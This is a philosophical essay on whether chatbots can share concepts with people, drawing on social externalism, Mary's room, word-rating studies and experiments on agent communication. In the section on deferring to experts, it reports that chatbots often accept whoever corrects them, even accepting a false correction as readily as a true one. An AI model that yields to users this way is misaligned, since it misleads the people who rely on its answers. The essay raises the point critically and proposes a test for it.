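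Burge then imagined the same man, with the same body and history, in a community where doctors use "arthritis" for a wider range of complaints, including the one in his thigh. There his belief would be true, and it would not be about arthritis. Nothing inside the man has changed, so the difference in content must come from the community.

The arthritis patient is a problem for molecularists because he doesn't make the inference from ARTHRITIS to *in a joint*, which is as strong a candidate for a core inference as any in medicine. But there are limits to how wrong someone can be and still have the concept. Burge thought that if a man used "orangutan" for a fruit drink, we shouldn't conclude that he believes he drinks apes.

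Unlike the patient, the chatbot knows the textbook definition of arthritis but has never had a sore joint. Butlin argues that social externalism still applies to it. Philosophers have proposed three ways a thinker's concept can get its content from a word, and he thinks all three would work for chatbots.

### Deferring to experts

The oldest proposal comes from Putnam and Burge and relies on deference:

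1. Experts have detailed and accurate conceptions, which fix the content of their concepts.
2. Other people take a concept to apply to whatever its word applies to, without knowing exactly what that is, and they are disposed to accept correction.
3. The content of their concepts therefore follows the content of the experts' concepts.

Butlin admits that nobody has said precisely what deference is or how it fixes content. His own test is whether a system would change its use of a concept and the associated word to match expert use. In his example, a chatbot has learned that a tattoo is an ink mark on the skin. When a user seems to have got a rash from a marker pen, the chatbot calls the pen mark a tattoo. It should stop using the word that way when the user corrects it. Butlin expects chatbots to pass this test because one that used words in its own way would do its job badly.

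Current chatbots pass part of this test. If the user later mentions a stamp that a nightclub put on her hand, a chatbot that doesn't call it a tattoo has applied the correction to a new case. Current chatbots can often do this because the correction is still in the text they are processing. But an ordinary conversation doesn't change the network's weights. Unless the product saves a note of the correction, the chatbot will start the next conversation without it and may again call a pen mark a tattoo.

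Suppose Burge's patient had amnesia, and came back every month with the same worry that he had arthritis in his thigh and accepted the same correction. Each time, he would still seem to have a false belief about arthritis, because he would be disposed to accept correction. So a chatbot that forgets a correction may still defer. Remembering the correction would be better evidence that it had changed the chatbot's concept and not just its next few answers.

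A more serious problem is that chatbots often agree with whoever corrects them. If a user insists that a mole is a tattoo, and the chatbot accepts this as readily as it accepted the correction about the pen mark, it is deferring to the user rather than experts. Its concept TATTOO might then have slightly different content in every conversation. A fair test would mix true and false corrections and check whether the chatbot accepted only the true ones, or at least gave more weight to a dermatologist than to someone guessing.

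Training might count as a more lasting kind of deference. When a model predicts the wrong word, the training procedure adjusts its weights to make the word that a person wrote more likely. But this pulls the model towards common usage, which isn't always expert usage. If most people wrote about arthritis of the thigh, a model trained on their writing would probably do the same. Butlin expects a medical chatbot's technical terms to depend on a knowledge base that its developers keep accurate. For those terms, he says, the chatbot might itself be one of the experts.

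### Taking for granted what a word refers to

Laura and François Schroeter have a theory that doesn't rely on experts. Someone who thinks that the morning star is bright, and then that the morning star is rising, takes it for granted that both thoughts are about the same thing. If her second thought were that the evening star is rising, she would need astronomy to connect the two. The Schroeters call the relation between her two thoughts about the morning star *apparent de jure co-reference*, which means that the thoughts seem to her guaranteed to be about the same thing because of how they present it.

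People treat each other's words in the same way. When Butlin learned of a kind of architecture called "prairie style", he acquired a concept that automatically took its content from the phrase. When he next heard the phrase, he could add what he heard to what he already knew without checking whether the speaker meant the same style. According to the Schroeters, a word and the concepts of everyone who treats it this way belong to a single *representational tradition*, and all the concepts in a tradition have the same content.

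To qualify, a chatbot must by default link its SHINGLES to the word "shingles" and use its information about the disease when a patient says the word. It must also recognize exceptions. If a patient says his back has hurt since he replaced the shingles on his roof, the chatbot should not treat a virus as a possible cause.

Current systems do something very like this, as *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod, 2024) describes. The network starts with one vector for each word, whatever the word means on that occasion. Each layer then replaces that vector with a weighted mixture of the vectors for the surrounding words, and training determines which words get the most weight. After several layers, "bank" has a different vector in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans. This lets the model separate different uses of a word while carrying information between uses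 that belong together.

One remaining doubt is that the Schroeters describe how things *seem* to a thinker, and it is controversial whether anything seems any way to a chatbot. We could require only that the chatbot treat the word as keeping its reference, but that is a weaker theory than theirs. A second doubt is whether a model has one concept for each word. In Anthropic's experiment with a Spanish passage, the swap changed which author the model named but not the language it wrote in. If a model has several loosely connected states where a person has one concept, it is less clear which of them belongs to the tradition.

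### Using other people's reports

The third proposal comes from Fodor and Millikan, who hold that a concept's content depends on what the thinker uses it to track. Butlin gives the example of a person who can't recognise the call of a curlew but has a friend who can. The friend says "curlew" when she hears one, and he thinks CURLEW when she says it. His concept therefore tracks curlews with her help. Fodor compares relying on other people in this way to using a scientific instrument.

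A chatbot could track headaches through its users. Suppose it has a symbol that becomes active when a user reports a headache. Users mostly report headaches when they have them, so when the symbol is active, the user usually has a headache. Some users will lie or mistake a toothache for a headache, but people who rely on their own senses make mistakes too.

To track headaches well, a chatbot has to distinguish someone who has a headache from someone who calls her tax return a headache or is writing a story about a man with a headache. Current chatbots usually give sensible replies in all three cases. However, many of the features researchers find inside models respond to a topic, so a feature for headaches might be active in all three. A better candidate for tracking headaches is a record that *this user* has one, like the record of symptoms that Butlin thinks a medical chatbot would need.

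Another problem with this proposal is that, on Fodor's theory, the chatbot's RASH might mean *report of a rash*. The comparison with instruments helps only a little. A doctor who reads a thermometer thinks about the patient's temperature, not the mercury, but she can also feel his forehead, while a chatbot that receives only text has only reports. Accounts based on deference or representational traditions avoid this problem because they take the concept's content from the word, and "rash" means *rash* in English whether or not the speaker has ever seen one.

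The three proposals explain what content a concept gets from a word, but none of them shows that a chatbot has concepts. Butlin's case that chatbots can represent things at all relies on his argument about what they are for.

### Do borrowed words need intentions?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a language model can't inherit a word's meaning. In their view, words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has the right intentions, and language models lack those intentions.

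Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example is a woman called Sita, who sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see what it is, so they naturally take her to be talking about the equipment. Their interpretation would make her statement true, but most people would still say that she said something false, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that her intention helps to fix what she said. They think the same applies to every word, because any string of letters could have belonged to a language in which it meant something else.

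It is enough that Sita has a concept of the animal, associates it with the word "bat", and speaks because of her thought about the animal. She doesn't have to think about her intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models have even this much. They point out that models process text in fragments that often don't match words or meaningful parts of words. They also say that a model gives "bat" the same vector whether the text is about animals or sport, and that developers train models only to predict fragments of text. So if models intend anything, they intend to predict the next fragment.

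The claim about "bat" is true only of the first step of processing, as Grindrod's account of the layers shows. The claim about training fits the early stage better than later reinforcement learning, which rewards results. Researchers can also test whether an internal state explains what a model outputs, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they swapped a model's Texas features for California ones. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that nothing makes the original features about Texas, since a set of vectors can be interpreted in endlessly many ways, but the same is true of the activity in Sita's brain. They say that people's implicit beliefs consist of inner units that correspond to things and vary with them, and this doesn't obviously exclude the states of a network.

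A separate argument is that deference can't take the place of intentions. Saul Kripke remarked that if he heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to his pet aardvark, he would not be using it to refer to the emperor. He would have got the name from people who use it for the emperor, so getting a word from a community can't be enough to refer to what they refer to. He would also have to intend to use it as they do.

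Mandelkern and Linzen think this intention may be very slight. They imagine Luke, a student who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano. If speakers referred to whoever fitted their beliefs, he would instead have said something true about Gödel, because his only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel. Luke's word refers to Peano because it came to him through a chain of speakers who used it for Peano. A language model might learn from the same sentence, so its lack of contact with Peano is no more of an obstacle than Luke's.

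The difference between Luke and ants that happen to trace the sentence in the sand may be that Luke implicitly intends to use words as his community does. Children have this intention long before they can talk about reference. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether language models have it too, so their disagreement with Hattiangadi and Schoubye is smaller than it appears. Mandelkern and Linzen have a good reply to the view that a system can't refer to things it has never perceived, but they offer no proof that models can intend anything.

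The final example is Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen that shows text and responds to his brainwaves. He learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would accept that his words refer to things outside the chamber. But Izzy is human, and nobody doubts that he can have intentions, so his case helps answer the objection about isolation but not the one about intentions.

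A version of Kripke's aardvark example could serve as a test. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she calls her rash Napoleon. If the chatbot then says that Napoleon is fading, and later answers a question about the Battle of Waterloo without mentioning her skin, it is keeping the new use of the name apart from the inherited one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a person who reused a name this way would need a second concept. Researchers could check whether the model has separate internal states for the two uses, and whether changing the state for the rash affects only the answers about the rash. A positive result would show that the chatbot has much of what Hattiangadi and Schoubye say an implicit intention consists of, though it wouldn't prove that the chatbot intends anything.

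They also argue that models are not sensitive to what words mean. A community could write exactly what English speakers write but mean something completely different by it, and a model trained on its texts would have the same weights and produce the same outputs as one trained on ours. This is true, but Burge's patient is also internally the same in both of his communities, and his thoughts still differ in content. A social externalist should therefore expect the two models to mean different things despite their identical weights.

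### A word can refer when nothing inside does

The word "rash" on a printed leaflet refers to rashes, but the leaflet has no concepts. So even if a chatbot's words refer, its internal representations may not. Whether the chatbot shares the concept RASH with the doctor is a question about those representations, while the dispute about intentions is mainly about the words.

Like Butlin, Grindrod doubts that the internal states of models trained only to predict text are about the world, and he thinks it would be odd if a relatively small amount of later training changed that. But he argues that the models' words can still be meaningful, because language is an existing system that new users can join.

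Grindrod gives two theories on which this is possible. One comes from Gareth Evans, who distinguished the producers of a naming practice from its consumers. Producers can meet the thing and recognise it, so they keep the information that goes with its name up to date. Consumers can use the name because they store this information. People today are only consumers of the name "Aristotle", but they still refer to him with it. Grindrod thinks that language models are consumers of all their words. He points out that even models without further training can often tell whether a name in a sentence belongs to a person, a place or an organisation. Evans thought that a speaker must intend to take part in a naming practice, a condition Grindrod has to drop.

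The other theory is Millikan's. She holds that people keep reproducing a word because it does something useful for both speakers and hearers, and that each new use gets its meaning from this history and not from the speaker's state of mind. An ant's trail in the sand has no such history, but Grindrod argues that a language model's outputs do, because the model has learned from its training text what leads people to use each word. He thinks this wouldn't be true of a very simple program that chose each word by looking only at the one before it. This line is hard to draw, though, since the simple program also writes "rash" after "skin" because people have found the phrase useful.

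The table compares these positions. Butlin's is the one he published in 2021, and Grindrod reports that he has since changed it.

| | Do the words refer? | Do the internal representations? |
|---|---|---|
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | No | No |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | They may, and isolation from the world doesn't prevent it | Not discussed |
| Grindrod | Yes | Not in models trained only to predict text |
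| Butlin | Yes for chatbots with a task in the world, no for pure predictors | The same |

Social externalism connects the two columns only for a system that has a concept to go with the word. If the chatbot has a reusable internal state that it links to "rash", and it uses the word as others do, then the state can take its content from the word. The experiments on language models suggest that they have roughly this kind of state. A leaflet has no internal state that could take its content from the word.

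### Mary and the colour red

A different objection is that some concepts require experience, whatever words a thinker knows. Philosophers call these *phenomenal concepts*. The usual examples are PAIN and RED, or at least the concept of what red looks like. Most of them discuss a case Frank Jackson published in 1982. Mary has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room and has learned every scientific fact about colour from books. When she walks out and sees a tomato, she seems to learn something new.

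One explanation is that she acquires the concept RED, or a new version of it, when she sees the tomato. Derek Ball argued in 2009 that she already had it:

1. The English word "red" expresses the concept RED.
2. If social externalism is true, someone can acquire the concept that a word expresses by learning to use the word.
3. Mary learned to use "red" from her books.
4. So Mary has RED before she sees anything red, and RED is not a phenomenal concept.

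Defenders of phenomenal concepts can reply that "red" expresses two concepts. Mary has one in her room, but nobody can acquire the other without seeing red. Butlin thinks this reply has awkward consequences. Suppose Mary says in her room that seeing red is a kind of conscious experience, and people outside say the same. On the two-concept view, they might be expressing a different thought from hers in the same words. Otherwise, they must either have two concepts for the one word or lack the phenomenal concept.

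However, having two concepts that go with one word is not so strange. People seem to have two when they take Paderewski for two men. Similarly, when Mary leaves her room, she might learn that the colour she has read about looks like *that*, which would give her a second mode of presentation of the same colour. The reply can therefore explain why her discovery seems new, but it doesn't show that she couldn't think about red before.

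The result for the chatbot is much the same on either view. If Ball is right, experience isn't necessary even for RED. If he is wrong, the chatbot lacks one concept of red but can still have the other, which Butlin argues would be enough to understand a sentence such as "rashes are typically red". Mary would understand it, since she knows the wavelengths of red light and what people associate with the colour. The chatbot's lack of experience matters more for ITCH than for RASH, because an itch is a sensation and there may be a concept of itching that only someone who has itched can have. A rash is a condition of the skin, which a doctor can study without ever having had one.

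Butlin makes a similar point about the body. When people read the word "kick", brain areas that control the legs become active, which might suggest that these areas are part of the concept. But the athlete Zion Clark, who was born without legs, certainly understands a report that someone kicked the winning penalty. Like Helen Keller and Mary, Clark has had plenty of other sensory experience that could help him, while a text-only chatbot has had none. Butlin accepts that a chatbot's conceptions may differ from ours more than Clark's, Keller's or Mary's do. He denies that such differences generally prevent understanding, but none of his human cases involves someone with no sensory experience.

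### Ratings of smell, touch and movement

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured how much this lack of experience affects models. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini to rate about 4,442 words that people had already rated under nearly the same instructions. Some questions were about general features, such as how exciting a word is or how easily it brings an image to mind. Others were about the senses or movement, such as how much one experiences a flower by smelling it or through actions of the torso.

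On most of the seven general features, the models' ratings correlated above 0.5 with the average human ratings. The correlations were significantly weaker for the senses and for movement. Because people also disagree with each other, the researchers compared single runs of each model with single people to test whether the model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. The table shows the number of features on which they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

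| Model | General features (7) | Senses (6) | Movement (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A lack of evidence for a difference doesn't prove that there was none, but the pattern is clear. It was much the same when the researchers combined features and compared the distances between words. Combining features matters because pasta and roses both smell strongly, but pasta is more like noodles once we also consider how it looks and tastes.

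GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on pictures as well as text, and they did better than the other two models on features related to vision. In their commentary *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) take this as evidence that visual input adds something to what language provides. The models differed in other ways too, so training on pictures may not fully explain the gap. Even with that training, Gemini matched people on none of the senses, while GPT-4 matched them on two kinds of movement it had never performed.

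These models are now old. Chlapanis and colleagues studied newer ones, which matched people more closely in ratings than in free associations. They also looked inside Google's Gemma models and found features related to the senses, internal states and social life. Ciaccio and Rinaldi ask how much information about sensory experience language already contains. If people regularly write about how things feel and smell, a model can learn a good deal about both from text.

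Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) show in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* how much a model can improve without any new experience. They trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's ratings of English words, adjusting its weights to bring its estimates closer to the human ones. This raised the correlation between word distances in the model's ratings and in people's ratings from 0.19 to 0.72. A version trained on Dutch words reached 0.58 in English, although its training ratings covered the senses but not movement.

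However, the improvement depended on the form of the task. When the researchers trained the model on questions and answers instead, its ratings improved far less, and those for hearing and smell did not improve at all. Some of the large gain may therefore reflect skill at giving ratings rather than a richer conception that the model could use for other purposes. This is also a reason for caution about deference, because a correction can permanently change a model's weights and still have little effect when the model uses the same word in a different task.

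*Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes the findings of Xu and colleagues as consistent with the idea that a lack of sensory experience limits how well models represent the meanings of concrete words. This is reasonable if "meaning" includes a person's conception, because the models evidently had less information than people do about how we smell, touch and handle things. But a model that underrates how much people feel rashes with their hands is certainly not as wrong as the man who calls his juice "orangutan". It might still be representing rashes, just as Burge's patient was thinking about arthritis when he thought he had it in his thigh.

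Better ratings wouldn't settle the question of content either. Mary could learn from a table of other people's answers that "tomato" scores high for vision and, with enough practice, predict the score for "cherry". She could do this in her black-and-white room without having seen either fruit in colour.

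## Successful communication as a test for shared concepts

People seldom compare ratings of words to find out whether they share concepts. They talk to each other, and if the conversation goes well, they assume that they do. The same reasoning seems to apply to AI systems:

1. Two parties communicate successfully only if they share the concepts they use.
2. People and AI systems communicate successfully.
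3. So people and AI systems share concepts.

Fodor relied on something like the first premise when he argued that concepts must be public. The second premise seems obvious to anyone who has had useful advice from a chatbot. The argument works only if "successfully" means the same thing in both premises, and the word can mean several things.

### Three standards of success

Suppose a mother writes to a chatbot that her son has a fever and spots that don't fade when she presses a glass against them, and the chatbot tells her to call an ambulance. She does, and the hospital treats the boy in time. We could judge this exchange by what got done, by what each party came to believe, or by what each came to know.

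| Standard | When the chatbot is the hearer | When the mother is the hearer |
|---|---|---|
| The task gets done | Its reply suits the boy's condition | She calls an ambulance |
| The hearer forms the intended belief | It comes to believe that the boy has spots of this kind | She comes to believe that he needs a hospital, as the chatbot meant her to |
| The hearer gains knowledge | It knows this from what she wrote, and isn't just right by luck | She knows this from what the chatbot wrote, and isn't just right by luck |

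The second premise is easy to support on the first standard, since people use chatbots every day to get things done. But a lift also meets that standard when someone presses 5 and gets out on the fifth floor, and nobody thinks the lift has the concept FIVE.

The other two standards are much harder to apply. When the chatbot is the hearer, it can form the intended belief only if it has beliefs and the concepts in them have the right content, which is what the argument is meant to prove. When the chatbot is the speaker, it must have meant the mother to believe something, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that language models mean anything. Even someone who rejects their view may doubt that chatbots follow conversations as people do. *Conversational Alignment With Artificial Intelligence in Context* (2025) suggests that the design of current language models may place basic limits on how well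 they handle context and common ground, the information that speakers take for granted between them.

We can't look inside other people either, but when we credit them with understanding us, we have reasons besides the successful conversation to think that they have beliefs. With a chatbot, the conversation is most of our evidence. Kabbach (2024), in *Language against Communication*, questions the human case too. He argues that theories of language presuppose that people understand each other, and that careful observation never established it. His own theory of communication does without shared meanings. The argument about machines faces a difficulty even if we don't go as far as he does.

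### Succeeding by misunderstanding

The argument could still work if the first premise were true on the first standard, meaning that completing a task required shared concepts. An experiment in *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) shows how the premise can be false.

In their game, two simple programs are in separate rooms. The sender detects a red or green light and sends a signal to the receiver, which then opens or closes a switch. Only one action is right for each light, and both programs get the same reward. Neither program starts with information about which action goes with which light, and the sender never observes what the receiver does. Over many games, each program plays both roles and reinforces whatever earned a reward.

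After 10,000 games, pairs of programs earned the full reward. But in about half of the games, the receiver did not do what the sender would have done with the same signal. The table uses invented signals to show how this can happen when the right actions are to open the switch for red and close it for green.

| | Sends for red | Sends for green | On receiving "ba" | On receiving "du" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
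| Program A | ba | du | closes | opens |
| Program B | du | ba | opens | closes |

When agent A sees a red light, it sends "ba" and agent B opens the switch. When B sees red, it sends "du" and A opens the switch. They never fail, although they use the two signals in opposite ways. A closes the switch when it receives "ba", so if it assumed that B did the same, it would wrongly conclude that closing the switch was the right action for red. In about 40 per cent of the 1,000 repetitions, the sender and receiver always responded to signals in the same way, and in another 40 per cent they never did.

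The mismatch showed only when a third program joined. After another 10,000 games, the group was still earning only 80 per cent of the maximum reward on average. But when three programs all played with each other from the start, their responses matched in 98 per cent of games, and a fourth could join them without lasting trouble. If A's signals work with both B and C, then B and C must respond to them in the same way. By the same reasoning, A and C must respond alike if B's signals work with both of them. All three therefore respond alike, which rules out the arrangement in the table. This depends on every pair playing together. When Kondylidis and colleagues kept two of the three apart, the share of games with matching responses fell back to half.

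The experiment is far simpler than any conversation about rashes, and "interpreting" a signal in it just means responding with one of two actions. But it shows that parties can have a perfect record on a task without using signals in the same way. The condition that removed the problem also gives some reassurance about chatbots. A chatbot learns from the writing of many people who talk to each other, and then talks to many people itself, so it is unlikely to use a common word in the opposite way from everyone else without anybody noticing. It could still differ in subtler ways that have led to the same action in every case so far.

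### The right man by luck

The first premise is more plausible on the stricter standards. The usual reason for thinking that successful communication takes more than shared reference is a case Brian Loar described in 1976. Smith and Jones are watching a television interview and don't realise that the man on the screen is someone they see on the train every morning and have just been discussing. Smith says "He is a stockbroker", meaning the man on television, but Jones thinks Smith means the man on the train.

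Jones now has a belief about the right man, and it is true if and only if what Smith said is true. But Jones has misunderstood Smith, so understanding requires more than sharing a reference.

The same thing could happen with a chatbot. Suppose a user asks whether "the cream" might have caused her rash. She means the cream in an unlabelled tube in her bathroom, but the chatbot thinks she means one that her doctor prescribed last year. If the tube happens to contain the prescribed cream, the chatbot's advice to stop using it applies to the right cream, and following that advice may well cure the rash. Anyone who judged the exchange by its outcome would count it as a success.

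In *The Publicity of Thought*, Onofri (2017) uses the third standard to explain why communication between Smith and Jones fails. They may correctly believe they are talking about the same man, but they don't *know* it, because they are right by luck. Richard Heck gave a similar explanation of misunderstandings about names, but later argued that people can understand each other without having the same thought. When two people look at a bottle from opposite sides and one calls it half-empty, both can know which bottle is meant, though each sees it differently. So Loar's case gives a reason to require more than shared reference, but it doesn't show that the concepts must be identical.

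### Knowing that it is the same thing

On *coordination* accounts, two people share a thought because of how their thoughts are connected, not because the thoughts have similar roles in their minds. On Onofri's account, for example, two thoughts are *linked* if their thinkers know, in the way the conversation requires, that both ascribe the same property to the same thing, and linked thoughts are the same thought. Simon Prosser has defended a similar account, and Onofri credits him with the point that puzzles about when two people have the same thought resemble older puzzles about identity, such as what makes someone the same person over time.

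Another of Loar's examples shows how this test differs from comparing inferences. Paul understands the English word "arthritis" correctly. While living in France, he picks up the word "arthrite", doesn't realise that it names the same disease, and comes to think, like Burge's patient, that he can have "arthrite" in his thigh. He tells a bilingual doctor in French that he has it in his ankles, and the doctor agrees. If similar inferences were what made concepts the same, the doctor's concept would match the one Paul expresses with "arthritis" rather than the one he expresses with "arthrite". But both know that they are talking about the same disease, since Paul means whatever the doctor means by "arthrite". On Onofri's account, they therefore share the thought Paul expressed in French, despite his mistake about thighs.

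This would make it much easier for the doctor and the chatbot to share a concept. Their inferences about rashes could differ as much as Paul's and his doctor's do about "arthrite", as long as each knew they were talking about the same thing. People can know this because they are looking at the same object, because one defers to the other, or because they remember what they were discussing. A chatbot that receives only text can't look at the patient's arm, but it might be able to rely on deference and the earlier part of the conversation.

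Most people who seem to share a thought have never spoken to each other. Onofri therefore adds that two thoughts are the same if a chain of linked thoughts connects them. Bourdoncle, in *Shareability of Thought and Frege's Constraint*, shows that this creates a problem, using a version of Kripke's Pierre, who thinks that "Londres" is pretty and "London" is not:

1. Pierre tells a bilingual friend in French that Londres is pretty.
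2. The friend, who knows that the two names are for one city, tells a neighbour in English that London is pretty.
3. The neighbour tells Pierre that London is pretty, and Pierre disagrees.

The thoughts are linked at every step, so the first and the last are the same thought. But Pierre accepts the first and rejects the last without being irrational. Since Frege, philosophers have taken this as proof that two thoughts are different.

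Bourdoncle suggests fixing this by counting a chain only if all the thoughts in it that belong to one person are linked for that person. Pierre's are not, so the chain no longer counts. But then whether two people share a thought can depend on someone else's confusion further along the chain, which has nothing to do with whether their own conversation went well. Bourdoncle admits that shared thoughts might then look like an artificial construction that explains nothing. He also objects that whether two people both think that 2 + 2 = 4 shouldn't depend on who has talked to whom.

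The direct links matter more than the chains for the argument about machines. On Onofri's account, the first premise is almost automatically true, because the knowledge that makes communication succeed also makes the thoughts the same. The argument therefore depends on the second premise. To support it, we would have to show that the chatbot *knows* it is talking about the same thing as the patient, and good advice isn't enough to establish this, as the case of the unlabelled tube shows.

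### Different concepts that are bound to match

Valente, in *Communicating and Disagreeing with Distinct Concepts*, agrees that a lucky match isn't enough for communication but denies that the speakers need the same concept. He identifies a concept by the rule that determines what it applies to. Suppose one person's concept applies to the only doctor in the village, and another's to the only bearded doctor in the village. The rules are different, and someone could accept that there is a doctor while doubting that there is a bearded one. But if both concepts apply to anyone, they apply to the same person, and anybody who understands the two rules can work this out. Valente thinks this guarantee is enough for the two people to communicate.

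Valente's main example is about the planet Neptune. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier inferred its existence from disturbances in the orbit of Uranus, so for him Neptune is whatever causes those disturbances. Valente imagines that Le Verrier has a brother, Baptiste, who knows no astronomy. For Baptiste, Neptune is whatever Le Verrier calls "Neptune". This rule ensures that Baptiste has the same thing in mind as his brother, so the two can talk about the planet and Baptiste can learn more about it by asking questions. Their concepts still differ. If Le Verrier had given the name to his cat, Baptiste's concept would have referred to the cat, while Le Verrier's would still have referred to whatever disturbs Uranus.

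If the chatbot's RASH presents rashes as whatever people call "rash", the chatbot is in Baptiste's position. It can communicate with the doctor without sharing her concept, so the first premise is false. This doesn't refute a weaker premise, that successful communication requires concepts that are bound to have the same reference. Such concepts may be all that a patient needs. But a concept like Baptiste's is of little use when the expert isn't there. Valente's example is a librarian who knows only that black holes are something physicists talk about. She can shelve a book about them correctly but can't do much else with the concept.

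Onofri and Valente disagree less than their terms suggest. Both think communication requires more than shared reference, and neither thinks it requires the same inferences. They dispute whether people whose concepts are connected in the right way have one concept or two. Valente has the better argument in the case of Baptiste, because a concept that could so easily have referred to a cat is hard to identify with the astronomer's. Others doubt that concepts have anything to do with Loar's case. Elmar Unnsteinsson, whom Valente cites, traces the failure to a false belief about what the conversation is about. On his account, Jones misunderstood Smith because he mistook the subject, whatever concepts the two men had.

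We cannot infer a shared concept from a successful exchange alone on any of these accounts. All of them require more than a lucky match, and a long run of successes seems to be good evidence against luck.

### Three hundred exchanges without a failure

Suppose a doctor checks 300 exchanges in which a chatbot advised patients about rashes, and finds no failures. If the chatbot fails with probability *p* each time, independently of the other exchanges, the probability of such a record is

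(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

When *p* is 1 per cent, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. So if the true failure rate were 1 per cent or higher, a record with no failures would occur less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call 1 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. This bound is roughly 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of exchanges, so the doctor would need about 3,000 exchanges without a failure to lower it to 0.1 per cent.

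The calculation assumes that she notices every failure. If she notices only one in five, perhaps because most rashes clear up regardless of the advice, the bound rises to about 5 per cent. The calculation also assumes that future patients resemble past ones, and this assumption most limits what a record of success can show about concepts.

A chatbot might have either of two concepts. One applies to any outbreak of inflamed skin, as the doctor's does, and the other applies only to outbreaks that look red or pink. Inflamed patches on pale skin nearly always look red, so both concepts apply. On dark skin they may look purple, grey or brown, and then only the first concept applies. If all 300 patients had pale skin, the record would be the same whichever concept the chatbot had.

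This could easily happen by chance. If one patient in 500 at the clinic has dark skin, the chance that none of the 300 does is 0.998³⁰⁰, or about 55 per cent. The bound of 1 per cent would still hold for that clinic. But if the chatbot is then used at a clinic where 40 per cent of patients with rashes have dark skin, and it misses half of their rashes, it will fail on 20 per cent of patients with rashes there. No one could have predicted this from the first clinic's record.

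A failure of communication wouldn't settle whether the chatbot and the doctor share a concept either. If the chatbot accepted a correction about its first patient with dark skin and then recognised similar rashes, a social externalist could say that, like Burge's patient, it had the concept all along but held a false belief, in this case about how rashes look. Successes and failures are evidence of how a concept is used, but we need a theory of content to say what follows about the concept itself.

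### Agents that could talk about noise

*How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) is the classic example of how successful communication can mislead. Bouchacourt and Baroni trained pairs of small neural networks to play a game that earlier researchers had designed. The sender saw two photographs of different kinds of thing, such as a beaver and a bayonet, and sent one of 100 symbols to tell the receiver which was the target. The receiver saw the photographs in random order and picked one. The photographs covered 463 kinds of thing. In a harder version, the receiver saw a different beaver and a different bayonet, so the networks couldn't rely on details of a particular photograph. Success at this version would suggest that the networks had a symbol for beavers.

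Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the photographs with random noise. The table shows how often the best pair from each version chose correctly. Guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time.

| Trained with | Same photographs | Different photographs | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

The noise images contained no beavers or bayonets, so the symbols can't have stood for them there. When the researchers kept a pair of noise images the same but switched which one was the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99 per cent of pairs. This suggests that the networks were comparing the two images in some way, which may have meant picking out the one with more of some property, rather than naming what was in either.

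The researchers also compared the networks' internal states by correlating lists of similarities, much as Laakso and Cottrell had. After successful training on the easier game, the correlation between sender and receiver was 0.98. Each correlated at only 0.33 with the input, although the input came from a network that classified photographs well. The similarity between two photographs of avocados fell from 0.82 in the input to −0.27 in the sender, while the similarity between photographs of a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

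By this measure, the networks shared almost everything, so the experiment isn't a counterexample to the first premise. It shows that two systems can share representations other than the ones an observer would attribute to them. This is less worrying in the case of the doctor and the chatbot. The two networks learned only from each other and were free to drift away from human concepts together, whereas a chatbot learns from human writing and talks to people, who already have their own concepts. But a regular user may also adapt by learning which phrasings get good answers, and much of the success may then be due to her.

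Later researchers took the warning seriously. *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* (2024) reports that recent studies have tested whether trained agents can communicate about noise, as a check on what they have learned. In *Speaking Your Language*, Lipinski, Sobey and colleagues (2024) trained agents to communicate about where things were in relation to each other, which the agents did with over 90 per cent accuracy. The researchers then worked out what some of the messages meant and sent the receiver messages of their own, and it chose correctly more than 78 per cent of the time. This is much better evidence of shared concepts than the agents' success with each other, because outsiders with human concepts could use the agents' language, whereas the third program in the signalling game could not use the language of the first two. It still doesn't show whether the receiver has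 our concept of being to the left of something or a different concept that gives the same answers in these pictures.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In these experiments, researchers hoped to find human concepts in a machine. The chess program AlphaZero also lets them test whether people can learn a machine's concepts. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and plays better than any person. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022) nevertheless found that many of its representations corresponded closely to human chess concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025) looked for concepts that people did not have and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

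They began with positions in which AlphaZero had chosen one line of play and rejected a worse one. Let **z**⁺ be the network's activation pattern at some step of the chosen line and **z**⁻ its pattern at the same step of the rejected line. They searched for a direction **v** such that

**v** · **z**⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻ at every step,

which means that the chosen line always has at least as much of whatever **v** stands for. Many directions satisfy this, so they took the one with the smallest total of absolute values, which tends to involve few units.

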